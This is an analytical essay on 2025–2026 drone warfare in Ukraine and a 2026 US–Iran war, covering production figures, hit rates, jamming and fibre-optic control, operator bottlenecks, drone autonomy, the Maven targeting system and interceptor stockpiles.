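Some of the growth figures are wrong. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) says in its text that deliveries rose to almost 3.7 times their earlier level, which is an increase of about 270 percent, not 370. *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (UA.NEWS, 2026) quotes the ministry's statement more fully. There, the delivery figure applies to FPV drones bought through one agency, and the ministry gives no figure for production growth. FPV contracts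 rose by only 54 percent, so deliveries may have grown so fast partly because the agency had delivered so little in 2025. Molloy understates growth, describing a rise from 5,000 drones in 2022 to 4.5 million in 2025 as 900 percent when it was 900-fold.

### What the drones achieved

Drones cause most casualties near the front. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* puts their share at 75 to 85 percent, and Army Technology put it at 70 to 80 percent of daily losses on both sides in April 2025. Molloy attributes 60 to 70 percent of Russia's damaged and destroyed equipment to small drones. These estimates include drones that drop bombs and return, so the share for FPV drones alone is lower. Ukraine's security council claims FPV drones cause 60 percent of Russian losses.

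Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months in a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025 and kept statistics on its flights. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he found that 43 percent of sorties hit their target and exploded. The rate fell to between 20 and 30 percent if he included missions the team had to refuse because of weather, faults or jamming. Most of the targets had already been hit by a mortar or by a bomb dropped by another drone. FPV drones may therefore get credit for some losses that other weapons would have caused anyway.

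Larger samples give similar hit rates. According to Asia Times, Magyar's Birds, one of Ukraine's best drone units, hit over 5,300 targets in more than 11,600 sorties in March 2025, which is about 46 percent. The national figures for April 2026, with 160,700 verified targets struck, work out at 45 percent. That rate includes reconnaissance flights, so the attack drones must have done better. But RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, which draws on fieldwork with Ukrainian forces, estimates that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the pilot's skill and the part of the front.

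At Jajcay's hit rate, a team needs 2.3 sorties per hit, or about three drones if it discards the quarter that don't work. Each sortie used about $500 of equipment, so a hit cost roughly $1,160. The military analyst Rob Lee said in *Ukraine's Cheap Drones Are Decimating Russia's Tanks* (2024) that destroying a tank could take 10 or more FPV drones. Those would cost at least $5,000, which is still a tiny fraction of the price of a tank.

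Russian casualties did not rise as Ukraine used more drones. According to Euromaidan Press, Russia lost 430,000 soldiers killed and wounded in 2024 and 418,000 in 2025. Over the same period, by Molloy's figures, Ukraine's drone use grew from about 10,000 a month to more than 200,000. The 10,000 figure looks low, but if numbers alone decided the result, even a much smaller increase in drone use would probably have raised casualties.

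Russia had switched from attacking with dozens of soldiers at once to sending groups of a few to slip through gaps in the Ukrainian line. It took about a third more territory in 2025 than in 2024, although ISW estimates that Ukraine made three FPV drones that year for every two that Russia made. In Lanchester's terms, Ukraine had many more shooters but fewer visible targets for each of them.

Russia's advance then slowed in 2026. Barros and Stepanenko of ISW calculate in *Ukraine's Intermediate Range Strike Campaign and a New Phase of the War* (2026) that it fell from 13.2 square kilometres a day in 2025 to 2.9 in the first four months of 2026, and that Russia lost a net 116 square kilometres in April. The Kyiv Independent reports that DeepState, a Ukrainian group that maps the front, recorded a Russian gain of 141 square kilometres that month. Even that pace is only about a third of ISW's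 daily figure for 2025. Ukraine claimed to have killed or seriously wounded 35,203 Russians in April, or about 250 for each square kilometre that DeepState says Russia gained.

Ukraine had more drones by then, but it was also attacking different targets. Ukrinform's *Ukraine gains advantage on battlefield thanks to drones* (2026) reports that ISW confirmed the locations of 41 medium-range Ukrainian strikes in January, 61 in February and 115 in March. They hit supplies, equipment and troops behind the front, and ISW thinks they impeded the Russian advance. For April, Ukraine counted 424 targets struck at ranges of 20 to 250 kilometres, less than 0.3 percent of all the targets its drones struck. If ISW is right, a few hundred well-chosen strikes a month made a large difference. Their effect is hard to separate from that of the FPV drones, though, because both increased at once.

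### From radio control to fibre-optic cable

Both armies began using FPV drones in late 2022, according to ISW. Ukraine turned to them because it was short of artillery shells. A study by CNAS, an American think tank, found that Ukraine pioneered FPV attacks and Russia quickly copied them. In the first year, the idea mattered more than the number of drones, since Ukraine's factories were making only a few thousand.

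In 2023 most FPV drones received commands on two radio bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. A jammer fills a band with noise, which keeps the pilot's commands from reaching the drone. Even after the radios had begun to improve, Russian jamming brought down the drone on 31 percent of the sorties that Jajcay's team flew, and Ukraine's own jammers did so on about another 3 percent. He found that flying was practically impossible when jammers were on in the target area. More of the same drones would not have helped there, because the jammers would have stopped all of them.

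Over the next year or two, manufacturers changed the radios. By 2025 drones used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and some had digital links that jumped between frequencies. Each army then needed many more jammers to cover the wider range, and Molloy reports that neither could cover all of it along the front. The new radios were a design change, but they worked as well as they did because the other side could not make and deploy enough jammers.

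Fibre-optic control replaced the radio link with a hair-thin glass cable, which the drone unwinds as it flies and which carries the pilot's commands and the video. The Ukrainian radio specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov documented the first Russian model on 7 March 2024, about a year and a half after FPV drones reached the battlefield. A week later, Ukrainians had built their own version.

Building fibre-optic drones in large numbers took much longer. One Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that it had made one in 2022, but the cable cost $1,000 for 500 metres. At that price, 10 kilometres would have cost $20,000, many times the price of the drone. Both countries bought spools from China, and production grew in 2024 and 2025. By mid-2025 a drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost only about twice as much as one with a radio, though Jajcay says Ukraine was chronically short of them.

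A Ukrainian company had a design for a fibre-optic drone two years before troops at the front needed it, and Ukraine could copy the Russian version in a week, but it lacked cheap cable. Russian forces used these drones to attack Ukrainian supply routes in the Kursk region, where jammers could no longer protect the trucks. In this phase, the advantage came from getting enough cable rather than from thinking of using it.

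Jammers can't stop fibre-optic drones, so soldiers have gone back to shooting them down with shotguns. This had some success in the woods around Kursk, where pilots had to fly slowly to keep the cable from catching on trees. The spool of cable also adds weight, so the drone can carry less explosive. The typical range in January 2026 was 15 to 25 kilometres, but Molloy cites later reports of 40 to 50 kilometres, and of Russian efforts to reach 65. Radio-controlled drones remain in use, some with terminal guidance.

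### Long-range drones against air defence

Each side also sends one-way attack drones deep into the other's territory. Russia was the first to do so on a large scale, and Sandboxx's *In 2025 Russia launched five times more drones against Ukraine* describes how quickly its campaign grew. The Ukrainian figures in this table come from Molloy. The table shows launches where possible because neither government publishes reliable production figures.

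| Period | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | No comparable figure | 110 launched |
| 2024 | About 11,000 launched (by division) | No comparable figure |
| 2025 | Over 54,000 launched | About 30,000 sorties |
| March 2026 | No comparable figure | 7,000 launched |
| May 2026 | No comparable figure | 9,418 shot down, by Russia's count |
| All of 2026 | 60,000 strike drones and 50,000 decoys planned | No comparable figure |

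Russia's plan for 2026 would mean about 300 drones a day, nearly half of them decoys. In January, however, Syrskyi said that Russia planned to make 1,000 drones a day (Lytvyn, 2026, *РФ планує випускати 1000 безпілотників на добу*). He almost certainly did not mean FPV drones, since Russia was already making more than 1,000 of those a day. If he meant long-range drones, Russia would be building 365,000 a year, nearly seven times as many as it launched in 2025.

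An attacker gains from mass only if the defence grows more slowly. CSIS found that about one Shahed in ten got through up to the end of 2024, and Molloy gives an interception rate of 92 percent for May 2026. Russia launched five times as many drones in 2025 as in 2024, so if the share getting through stayed near one in ten, it hit about five times as many targets. Ukraine's defences would have had to grow fivefold to keep that share from rising.

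Cheap interceptor drones made that growth possible. A Ukrainian unit first brought down a fixed-wing drone with an FPV drone in February 2024. By December 2025 the procurement agency was supplying almost 950 interceptors a day, according to Militarnyi's *Ministry of Defense of Ukraine Increased Contracting of Interceptor Drones*. Going from the first success to mass production took less than two years, which shows how much a new design can achieve when it is also easy to build.

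The results are harder to judge because published counts differ widely. UNN's *The Ministry of Defense stated that the military has already received twice* (2026) reports a claim that interceptors shot down 33,000 Russian drones in March 2026. Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Russia to Double Jet Drone Strikes to 50%*, gives a total of 3,500 for May. Worse defences are unlikely to explain a nearly tenfold drop in two months, so the March figure probably includes the small reconnaissance drones that fly over the front.

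At 950 a day, Ukraine would receive about 347,000 interceptors a year, or three for every strike drone and decoy in the Russian plan. Even if crews could not tell decoys from strike drones, using one $2,500 interceptor on each of the 50,000 decoys would cost $125 million, about as much as 42 Patriot missiles. But interceptors have a short range, so those around one city cannot help if Russia sends hundreds of drones at another in one night. Ukraine's size also gives its crews time to track a Shahed before it arrives. Forces News reports warnings that the same method might work less well in the Baltic states, where distances are shorter and NATO would need thousands of interceptors.

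Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones. In June 2026 Syrskyi said Russia planned to raise their share of its strikes to half. By September Ukraine was stopping only about 55 percent of them, compared with more than 90 percent of propeller-driven drones, according to Zelensky's figures in *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions* (Fratsyvir, 2026).

At those rates, about 1,230 of the more than 2,730 jet-powered drones Russia had launched by 26 September got through. To get the same number through with propeller-driven drones, 90 percent of which were intercepted, Russia would have had to launch 12,300. The better engine therefore saved it from launching more than 9,000 additional drones in less than a month. On these figures, a jet-powered drone would be worth buying at up to four and a half times the price of a propeller-driven one.

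Russia gained more from making its drones faster than it could have by doubling or tripling production, though the advantage may not last. Ukraine is testing new interceptors in combat and wants to raise its success rate against jet-powered drones to 90 percent, which would wipe out most of that advantage. Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and other loitering munitions in 2027, according to Ukrainian intelligence. It apparently wants to make as many as it can while they still get through.

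Ukraine's long-range drones went through a similar cycle. Fire Point introduced its FP-1 in late 2024 and seems to have caught Russian air defences by surprise. The drone's success rate then fell steeply over a long period, but showed signs of recovery by mid-2026, according to Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving*. RUSI researchers who interviewed Ukrainian officers estimated that about 10 percent of Ukraine's strike drones reached their targets, as Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports.

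The campaign could succeed with a hit rate of one in ten, because 7,000 launches a month would still mean 700 hits. Russia is too large to defend everywhere, and a few drones can do great damage to a target full of fuel. Between January and May 2026, Ukraine hit at least 15 oil refineries. By Molloy's estimates, between a third and nearly 40 percent of Russia's refining capacity was out of action. Ukraine achieved these results despite losing most of its drones to the defences, because it launched so many and chose its targets well.

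### Chinese parts, foreign aid and older weapons

Neither Russia nor Ukraine has ever been far ahead in technology. Each could capture the other's drones, understand them and build something similar, sometimes within days. A better design therefore brings a short advantage, and production matters again as soon as both sides have the design. The war therefore offers no evidence about fighting an opponent whose weapons are decades ahead, the case Aschenbrenner imagines.

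The output figures also overstate how much the two countries make on their own, since both depend on Chinese parts. Ukraine is replacing some of these parts with its own, but in the first two months of 2026 it ordered a record number of small multirotor drones, including Chinese Mavic, Autel and Matrice models, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Doubles Multicopter Drone Procurement in Early 2026* (2026). If China stopped supplying either country, that country's output could fall quickly, however many assembly workshops it had.

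Ukraine also relies on its allies' money. Britain promised it at least 120,000 drones for 2026 (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK MoD to supply 120,000 UAVs to Ukraine in 2026*), and in October the European Union paid out 1.2 billion euros for drones and missiles. Ukrainian officials say they could make 20 million drones a year if allies paid for them. Yet Powers reports that 15.4 billion euros of the EU defence support available for 2026 was still unused in October, so a lack of money was probably not the only limit on production.

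Drones have not replaced older weapons either. A mortar shell costs less than $100, and a good crew can hit a target within five minutes, while Jajcay's drone team needed about 15 minutes in ideal conditions. Mortars also work in fog, at night and under jamming. Jajcay never saw his team hit anything beyond artillery range, and he advised NATO armies to buy mortar ammunition before FPV drones. His experience predates the wide use of fibre-optic drones, which resist jamming but are still limited by bad weather.

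RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* argues that commanders should ask which combination of weapons will inflict the greatest losses on the enemy relative to their own. Drones have made it very hard to move large forces near the front. Kaushal, in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, finds that Russia still has no coherent way to restore its ability to do so. Russia's gains in 2025 came largely from small groups of soldiers who got past the drones on foot.

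## Autonomy and the shortage of drone operators

An FPV drone needs a pilot, who in turn needs training, a radio link that reaches the target, and a hiding place within range. If an army has more drones than its crews can fly, the extra drones go unused. Because of this limit, called the operator bottleneck, a country could double its output of piloted drones without hitting more targets.

Radio links also limit the crews. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers, describes signal delays of two to three seconds. Hills and buildings block the signal. Two pilots using the same video channel in the same area disrupt each other, so a new crew may have to wait. Fibre-optic cable avoids these problems, but each drone still needs a pilot.

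### A model of the bottleneck

Let D be the number of working drones that reach the crews each day, C the number of crews, n the number of sorties each crew can fly in a day, and p the share of sorties that succeed. Then:

successful strikes per day = min(D, C × n) × p

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose an army receives 10,000 drones a day and has 1,000 crews that can each fly six sorties a day. The crews can fly only 6,000 of the drones, and if 20 percent succeed, the army makes 1,200 successful strikes. The other 4,000 drones go into storage. The table changes one variable at a time, and all its numbers are illustrative.

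| | Drones a day | Sorties the crews can fly | Success rate | Successful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 6,000 | 20% | 1,200 |
| Twice the drones | 20,000 | 6,000 | 20% | 1,200 |
| Twice the crews | 10,000 | 12,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
| Autonomy that improves aim | 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% | 3,600 |
| Autonomy that also allows four times the sorties | 10,000 | 24,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
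| The same autonomy and twice the drones | 20,000 | 24,000 | 60% | 12,000 |

At the starting point, doubling the number of drones adds no successful strikes because there are too few crews to operate them. Once autonomy has removed that shortage, doubling the number of drones doubles the number of successful strikes, and each extra drone is also three times as likely to succeed as before.

Autonomy allows more sorties if a crew can hand a drone over to its software and launch the next one sooner, or if one person can oversee several drones. It could also increase the number of crews by shortening training. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, though they would still have to learn to handle explosives and stay hidden.

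The model also shows why armies target drone crews. At the starting point, killing one crew prevents 1.2 successful strikes a day, or about 72 in total if its replacement takes two months to train, while destroying the 4,000 surplus drones prevents none. Ukraine has formed units to destroy Russian drone crews, and Babel, a Ukrainian news site, reports that Ukrainian forces attacked 26 percent more Russian pilot positions in March 2026 than in February.

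### Russia's search for crews

In Euromaidan Press' *Russia aims for 101,000 drone troops by April*, Syrskyi says Russia makes 19,000 FPV drones a day but Ukraine still leads in using them. The Polish defence site Portal Obronny puts Ukraine's lead in the use of strike drones at 1.3 to 1. Ukraine flies more than 11,000 drone missions a day, according to Babel. At that ratio, Russia would be flying about 8,500, less than half its reported daily output.

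A shortage of crews is only one possible explanation for the gap. Some drones are faulty or go into storage, and the Ukrainian missions include reconnaissance flights. The figure of 19,000 a day is also close to the average rate Russia planned for 2026, so it may not refer to drones that reached the front.

Russia is trying to find more people. Early in 2026 Syrskyi said its drone force had 80,000 personnel and could reach almost 210,000 by 2030, according to Euromaidan Press' *Syrskyi: Russians plan to boost its drone forces*. *Russia plans to increase its unmanned systems forces to 165,000 personnel* (Balachuk, 2026) reports that the force had grown to 101,000 by April and that Russia planned to have 165,500 by the end of the year. These are Ukrainian intelligence figures. To meet the year-end target, Russia would have to add more than 7,000 people a month and replace its casualties.

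Portal Obronny reports that Russia has cut operator training from three months to two. With the same number of places, its schools could train 50 percent more operators a year. But if the shorter course reduced operators' success rate by a third, say from 30 percent to 20, the extra operators would not increase the total number of successes.

The headcount also overstates the number of pilots, because a drone force needs mechanics, drivers and headquarters staff as well. If Russia's 101,000 drone troops flew all of the estimated 8,500 missions a day, that would be one a day for every 12 people. ISW's *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations* found that operators in Russia's regular units also had to join infantry assaults or work as medics and signallers.

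Volunteers have done much of Russia's drone training. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes Project Archangel, which a Russian entrepreneur founded in 2022. It has opened centres in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied Ukraine, and has trained thousands of people, usually in two to three months. Bondar thinks such schools turned new drones into usable weapons faster than the army's own training system could.

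### What the software does

People use "autonomous" for anything from a drone that steers itself for a few seconds to one that chooses whom to attack. These levels of autonomy differ in how much work they leave for a person.

| Level | What the software does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | Flies the final approach | Flies the drone to the area, finds the target and chooses it |
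| Automatic target recognition | Detects and labels possible targets | Decides which of them to attack |
| One operator, several drones | Flies the drones and divides the work among them | Sets the mission and approves the targets |
| Full autonomy | Finds, chooses and attacks targets | Prepares and launches the drone |

The evidence is strongest for terminal guidance. With VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot locks on to a target in the video and the drone flies the rest of the way. If jamming cuts the link before lock-on, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it is past the jamming. Portable Russian jammers protect a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, so a drone that locks on from further away no longer needs its radio when it enters that radius.

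Ukrainian operators told CSIS that FPV missions typically succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Nobody measured this in a controlled trial, and some of the companies sell the systems. The gain also depends on the starting success rate. Jajcay's team hit its target on 43 percent of sorties without autonomous navigation, so reaching 75 percent would less than double its success rate.

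A Ukrainian trial in September 2026 provides firmer evidence. The defence ministry and Brave1, a government-backed defence innovation cluster, tested drones from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company passed with two hits in three attempts. Six of the seven passed, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026).

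The ministry did not publish an overall hit rate, but the pass rate gives a rough idea of it. If each attempt has a probability p of hitting, a company passes with probability 3p² − 2p³. At a hit rate of 75 percent, 84 percent of companies would pass, or about six in seven. At 50 percent, the chance of six or more of seven passing would be about 6 percent. The trial therefore supports a hit rate well above half, at least on a test range. The published rules do not mention jamming, bad weather or decoys.

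The trial also matters because of earlier doubts about whether the drones could hit moving vehicles. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* had reported that they could not yet hit moving trucks, although manufacturers told CSIS that theirs could hit vehicles travelling at 64 or even 80 kilometres an hour.

Terminal guidance was still rare in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones out of nearly two million. The Ukrainian defence ministry says hits with AI guidance rose tenfold between the start of 2026 and September, according to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, but it does not give the starting number.

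Russia also has large numbers of drones with terminal guidance. Bondar reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a foam and plywood attack drone that originally cost about $300, has basic homing software. The software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, but cannot distinguish a tank from a car. Russia launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the much more expensive Lancet. The Lancet's maker credits it with hitting a fast Ukrainian naval drone, but Ukrainian specialists who watched the video thought a person had probably steered the Lancet all the way to the target.

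Automatic target recognition helps the operator find targets. CSIS found that its range had increased from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in good conditions. One Ukrainian system, ZIR, can pick out infantry, trucks, artillery and tanks. The range figures come from developers and users, and do not measure how often the software is right.

There is much weaker evidence for one person controlling several drones. Vision of Humanity, a publication of the Institute for Economics and Peace, mentions a demonstration in which a single operator controlled more than 200 drones. In early 2025 CSIS found only small experiments with swarms in Ukraine. The Russian company Kronshtadt had promised since 2021 that one aircraft would direct up to ten smaller drones, but Bondar found no sign that the aircraft had ever done so in combat.

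Russia's V2U drone may be fully autonomous. Early versions that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried modems, but those from October and November had no way of communicating with an operator. They carried an Nvidia computer and, reportedly, image-recognition software that could find vehicles and people. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* repeats CSIS's earlier finding that no fully autonomous weapons were in use in Ukraine, but this predates the drones without modems.

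The evidence that V2Us cooperate is less convincing. Groups of six or seven fly together and may recognise one another by markings on their wings, though Bondar says this is only an inference. In May 2025 seven of them reportedly left their planned route, circled over a group of vehicles and civilians, and attacked. But V2Us intercepted in the following weeks still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the seven. No reliable hit rate for the V2U is available.

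### Robots on the ground

Zelensky said Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026. That is about 245 a day, or roughly 2 percent of the number of drone missions. Euromaidan Press' *Russia building a 165,000-strong drone army. We cannot afford to stop* reports that the robots completed over 50 percent more tasks in March than in February. Zelensky also said they had saved lives more than 22,000 times. That would be true only if every mission would otherwise have killed someone, but most of the robots carry supplies.

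On 13 April he announced that ground robots and drones had, for the first time in the war, captured a Russian position without infantry. The Russians surrendered and Ukraine had no casualties. He did not claim that the machines had acted on their own, and people very probably controlled them remotely. Soldiers had done so in a similar attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, when dozens of ground robots and FPV drones destroyed Russian positions. After the 2026 capture, soldiers presumably still had to collect the prisoners and hold the position.

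Remote control keeps the soldier out of danger, but it does not relieve the shortage of operators. A robot that takes an hour to deliver supplies can occupy its driver for the whole hour. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had hardly begun to develop autonomous navigation for ground vehicles, which must cross mud, craters and debris that a drone can fly over.

### What would be scarce after pilots

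The next shortage might be of targets. The last row of the illustrative table has 12,000 successful strikes a day. Euromaidan Press' *Russia rushes to 101,000 drone troops by April* (2026) reports that Ukraine claimed 105,200 hits in February 2026, or about 3,800 a day. Ukraine claimed about 5,400 a day in April. An army that could strike 12,000 times a day would have to find more than twice as many targets as Ukraine did in April, while the enemy hid better and moved in smaller groups. Drones that search for targets themselves would help, but searching drains their batteries.

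People also have to carry the drones forward, charge them, attach the warheads and launch them, often within range of enemy drones. Others have to maintain the software. Fitting ZIR to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month, and developers have to retrain their recognition software as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys.

Chips are cheap but could still run short. A terminal guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs $50 to $100, so equipping seven million drones with one each would cost $350 million to $700 million. More advanced drones need better computers, and Russia cannot easily make its own. Bondar examined 705 AI-related components found in Russian drones and attributed 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory to American companies. Sanctions have not stopped this trade. If they did, Russia could still build millions of drones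 but would have trouble making them autonomous.

Recognition errors become more serious when no one checks the result. Suppose a drone sees 1,000 vehicles, of which ten are military. If its software recognises 95 percent of the military vehicles and mistakes only 1 percent of the civilian ones for military, it will pick out about ten of each, and about half its attacks would hit civilians. The problem is smaller near the front, where few civilians drive, than on roads far behind it. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a navigation error on a 200-kilometre flight could lead a drone to endanger civilians or its own side.

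Human approval reduces these errors but limits the number of attacks. Ukraine's defence ministry says a person decides whether to use a weapon. Israeli analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system called Lavender suggested in Gaza. Even at that speed, one operator with 200 drones would need about 67 minutes to approve a target for each. More operators could share the work, but the number of operators would again limit the attack.

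A country could avoid this limit by dropping human approval, as Russia seems to have done with the V2U. International rules do not yet prevent it. In November 2025, 156 countries voted for a UN resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, but Russia, the United States and Israel voted against it and China abstained.

### Better software or more drones

Suppose country A has better software and receives 5,000 drones a day, while country B receives 15,000. Autonomy lets A use all of its drones, and 75 percent succeed, which gives 3,750 successful strikes a day. B's pilots can fly only 6,000 of its drones, and 20 percent of those succeed, which gives 1,200 successful strikes, about a third of A's total.

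If B then develops software that lets it use all its drones and succeeds half the time, it will make 7,500 successful strikes, twice as many as A, even though B's software is still worse than A's. A cannot regain the lead by improving its aim, because even a perfect success rate would give it only 5,000 successful strikes.

Autonomy therefore gives an advantage to the side with better software while its opponent still depends on pilots. Once both sides have software that is good enough, the advantage goes to the side with more drones. In the war in Ukraine, both sides are already close to having good enough software for terminal guidance. CSIS argues that encryption protects Ukraine's lead by making its software hard to copy, but Russia does not have to copy it. Russia's V2U drone reportedly uses YOLOv5, an image-recognition program that anyone can download.

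A lead in full autonomy might last longer, because software that could find hidden soldiers and reliably tell them from civilians would need better chips and large amounts of battlefield data. Neither side has demonstrated such software.

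## What the war between the United States and Iran shows

The war between the United States and Iran shows better than the war in Ukraine what a large design lead can do against an enemy that relies on cheap drones and missiles, because the United States was far ahead of Iran in aircraft, sensors and targeting software.

The main American air campaign against Iran was short, but by early December the war was in its tenth month. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February, according to ABC News' *4 phases of the Iran war* (2026). The American air campaign, Operation Epic Fury, ended with a ceasefire on 8 April. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) recounts that the two countries agreed on a memorandum in June, but it soon collapsed over the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil.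 By late July they had been exchanging fire for several weeks. In early December the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran said it would keep the strait closed until its seven conditions were met, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

### What the air campaign achieved

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 28 March they had struck over 11,000 targets and made over 11,000 combat flights, according to the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from CENTCOM, the American military command for the Middle East. Iran destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, most of them apparently on the ground.

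The bombing probably reduced Iran's attacks. The United Arab Emirates alone detected 1,422 drones in eight days, or 178 a day, according to Zakaria's *Iran and the new arithmetic of war*. Iran launched about 4,400 drones at all countries during the campaign, which leaves fewer than 3,000 for the other 31 days, or at most 96 a day. Its launch rate therefore fell by at least 46 percent, though Iran may also have been running out of drones or saving them.

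American aircraft also attacked Iranian industry. Iran had been building up drone production since the 1980s, according to the Carnegie Endowment. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House's list of targets includes 1,450 industrial targets. A country whose aircraft can reach enemy factories can use its lead in weapon design to cut the enemy's production. Lanchester's equations leave out this effect if they treat each side's monthly output as fixed.

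### What the Maven system contributed

The Maven Smart System is a targeting and planning platform that the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar data and other intelligence on one map. Image-recognition software marks possible targets, which human analysts check. Maven then compares distance, fuel and time to suggest aircraft or other weapons that could strike each target. An officer can order the strike from the same screen. A large language model, Anthropic's Claude, helped users search documents and work out possible plans.

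The clearest measure of how much labor Maven saves comes from US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. Cutting staff a hundredfold doesn't allow a hundred times as many strikes, because aircraft still have to carry the bombs.

CSIS also describes the first day's 1,000 targets as ten times what was possible before Maven. AI was not the only reason for that increase. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said some of the planning had been years in the making, according to Dunlop (2026). American forces had also been building up in the region for weeks, and planners could have chosen many of the fixed targets, such as headquarters and air defence sites, well before the war.

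After three weeks, the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Maven was presumably no slower by then, so the number of aircraft, weapons or worthwhile targets probably limited the pace. AI may have helped most when plans changed, since American aircraft often received new targets mid-flight.

The Pentagon has released evidence of how much people used Maven, but not of how many strikes it made possible. It told Breaking Defense (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*) that daily use peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, but declined to give specific examples of what the software had produced.

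Faster targeting also doesn't correct bad information. On the first day, an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports a preliminary finding that American intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. Officials blamed human error, and it is unclear whether AI played a part.

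### What Iran's drones and missiles achieved

Iran's attacks did serious damage despite its much weaker forces. Its missiles destroyed a $300 million E-3 early-warning aircraft, leaving the United States with only 15 of them. They also hit five refuelling aircraft and several radars.

The share of Iranian missiles and drones that the defenders stopped is uncertain. Scharre (2026) writes that the United States, Israel and the Gulf countries shot down 1,700, which would be only about a quarter of the 6,600 Iran launched. But the Emirates alone detected almost 1,700 in eight days, so Scharre's figure is probably an early or partial count.

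Estimates of the interceptors used are better, though they also rely on incomplete public data. The two most important types were the Patriot and THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense), which stops ballistic missiles at higher altitudes. CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* gives these CSIS estimates from April:

| | Patriot | THAAD |
|---|---|---|
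| American stock before the war | About 2,300 | About 355 |
| Used during the air campaign | 1,050–1,430 | 190–290 |
| Share of stock used | About 45–61% | About 54–82% |
| Average time from order to delivery | 3 years 6 months | 4 years 5 months |

By late July, CSIS estimated that 65 percent of the Patriot interceptors were gone and as few as 759 remained, according to ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026). The THAAD figures are less consistent. Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* puts the remaining stock at about 250, but the April figures would leave no more than 165. In August, CNN reported that the United States had used nearly 80 percent of its THAAD interceptors, according to Israel National News' *Iran war drained US THAAD and Patriot missile stocks* (2026).

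Lockheed Martin currently makes about 600 Patriot missiles a year. At that rate, replacing those used in the air campaign would take about two years, even if American forces received every one. ABC News, citing CSIS, puts American production at only 183 a year, perhaps because that figure excludes missiles made for other countries. At 183 a year, replacement would take six to eight years. Lockheed Martin also plans to raise its THAAD capacity from 96 interceptors a year to 400.

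An American official told CBS News that restoring both stocks to their December 2025 levels would take until 2030. Those levels were already low. General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, had warned before the war that the shortage would last another five years. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, says claims of munitions shortages are false.

Mark Cancian, one of the CSIS analysts, blames decisions made after the Cold War. The Pentagon expected short regional wars, so it bought fewer munitions and encouraged defence companies to merge. The number of large contractors fell from 51 to five, and those that remained had little spare capacity for an emergency.

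### The cost of shooting down a Shahed

Scharre gives the price of a Patriot as $4 million, a Coyote interceptor as about $125,000, and a newer interceptor drone called Merops as about $15,000. He puts the Shahed at $35,000 but mentions recent estimates of $7,000, while Basu and Demarest (2026), in *How drones have changed the nature of war*, give a range that goes up to about $50,000. The table gives the defender's cost-exchange ratio at each price, again assuming that one shot is enough:

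| Interceptor | Shahed costs $7,000 | Shahed costs $35,000 | Shahed costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | 571 | 114 | 80 |
| Coyote | 18 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Merops | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

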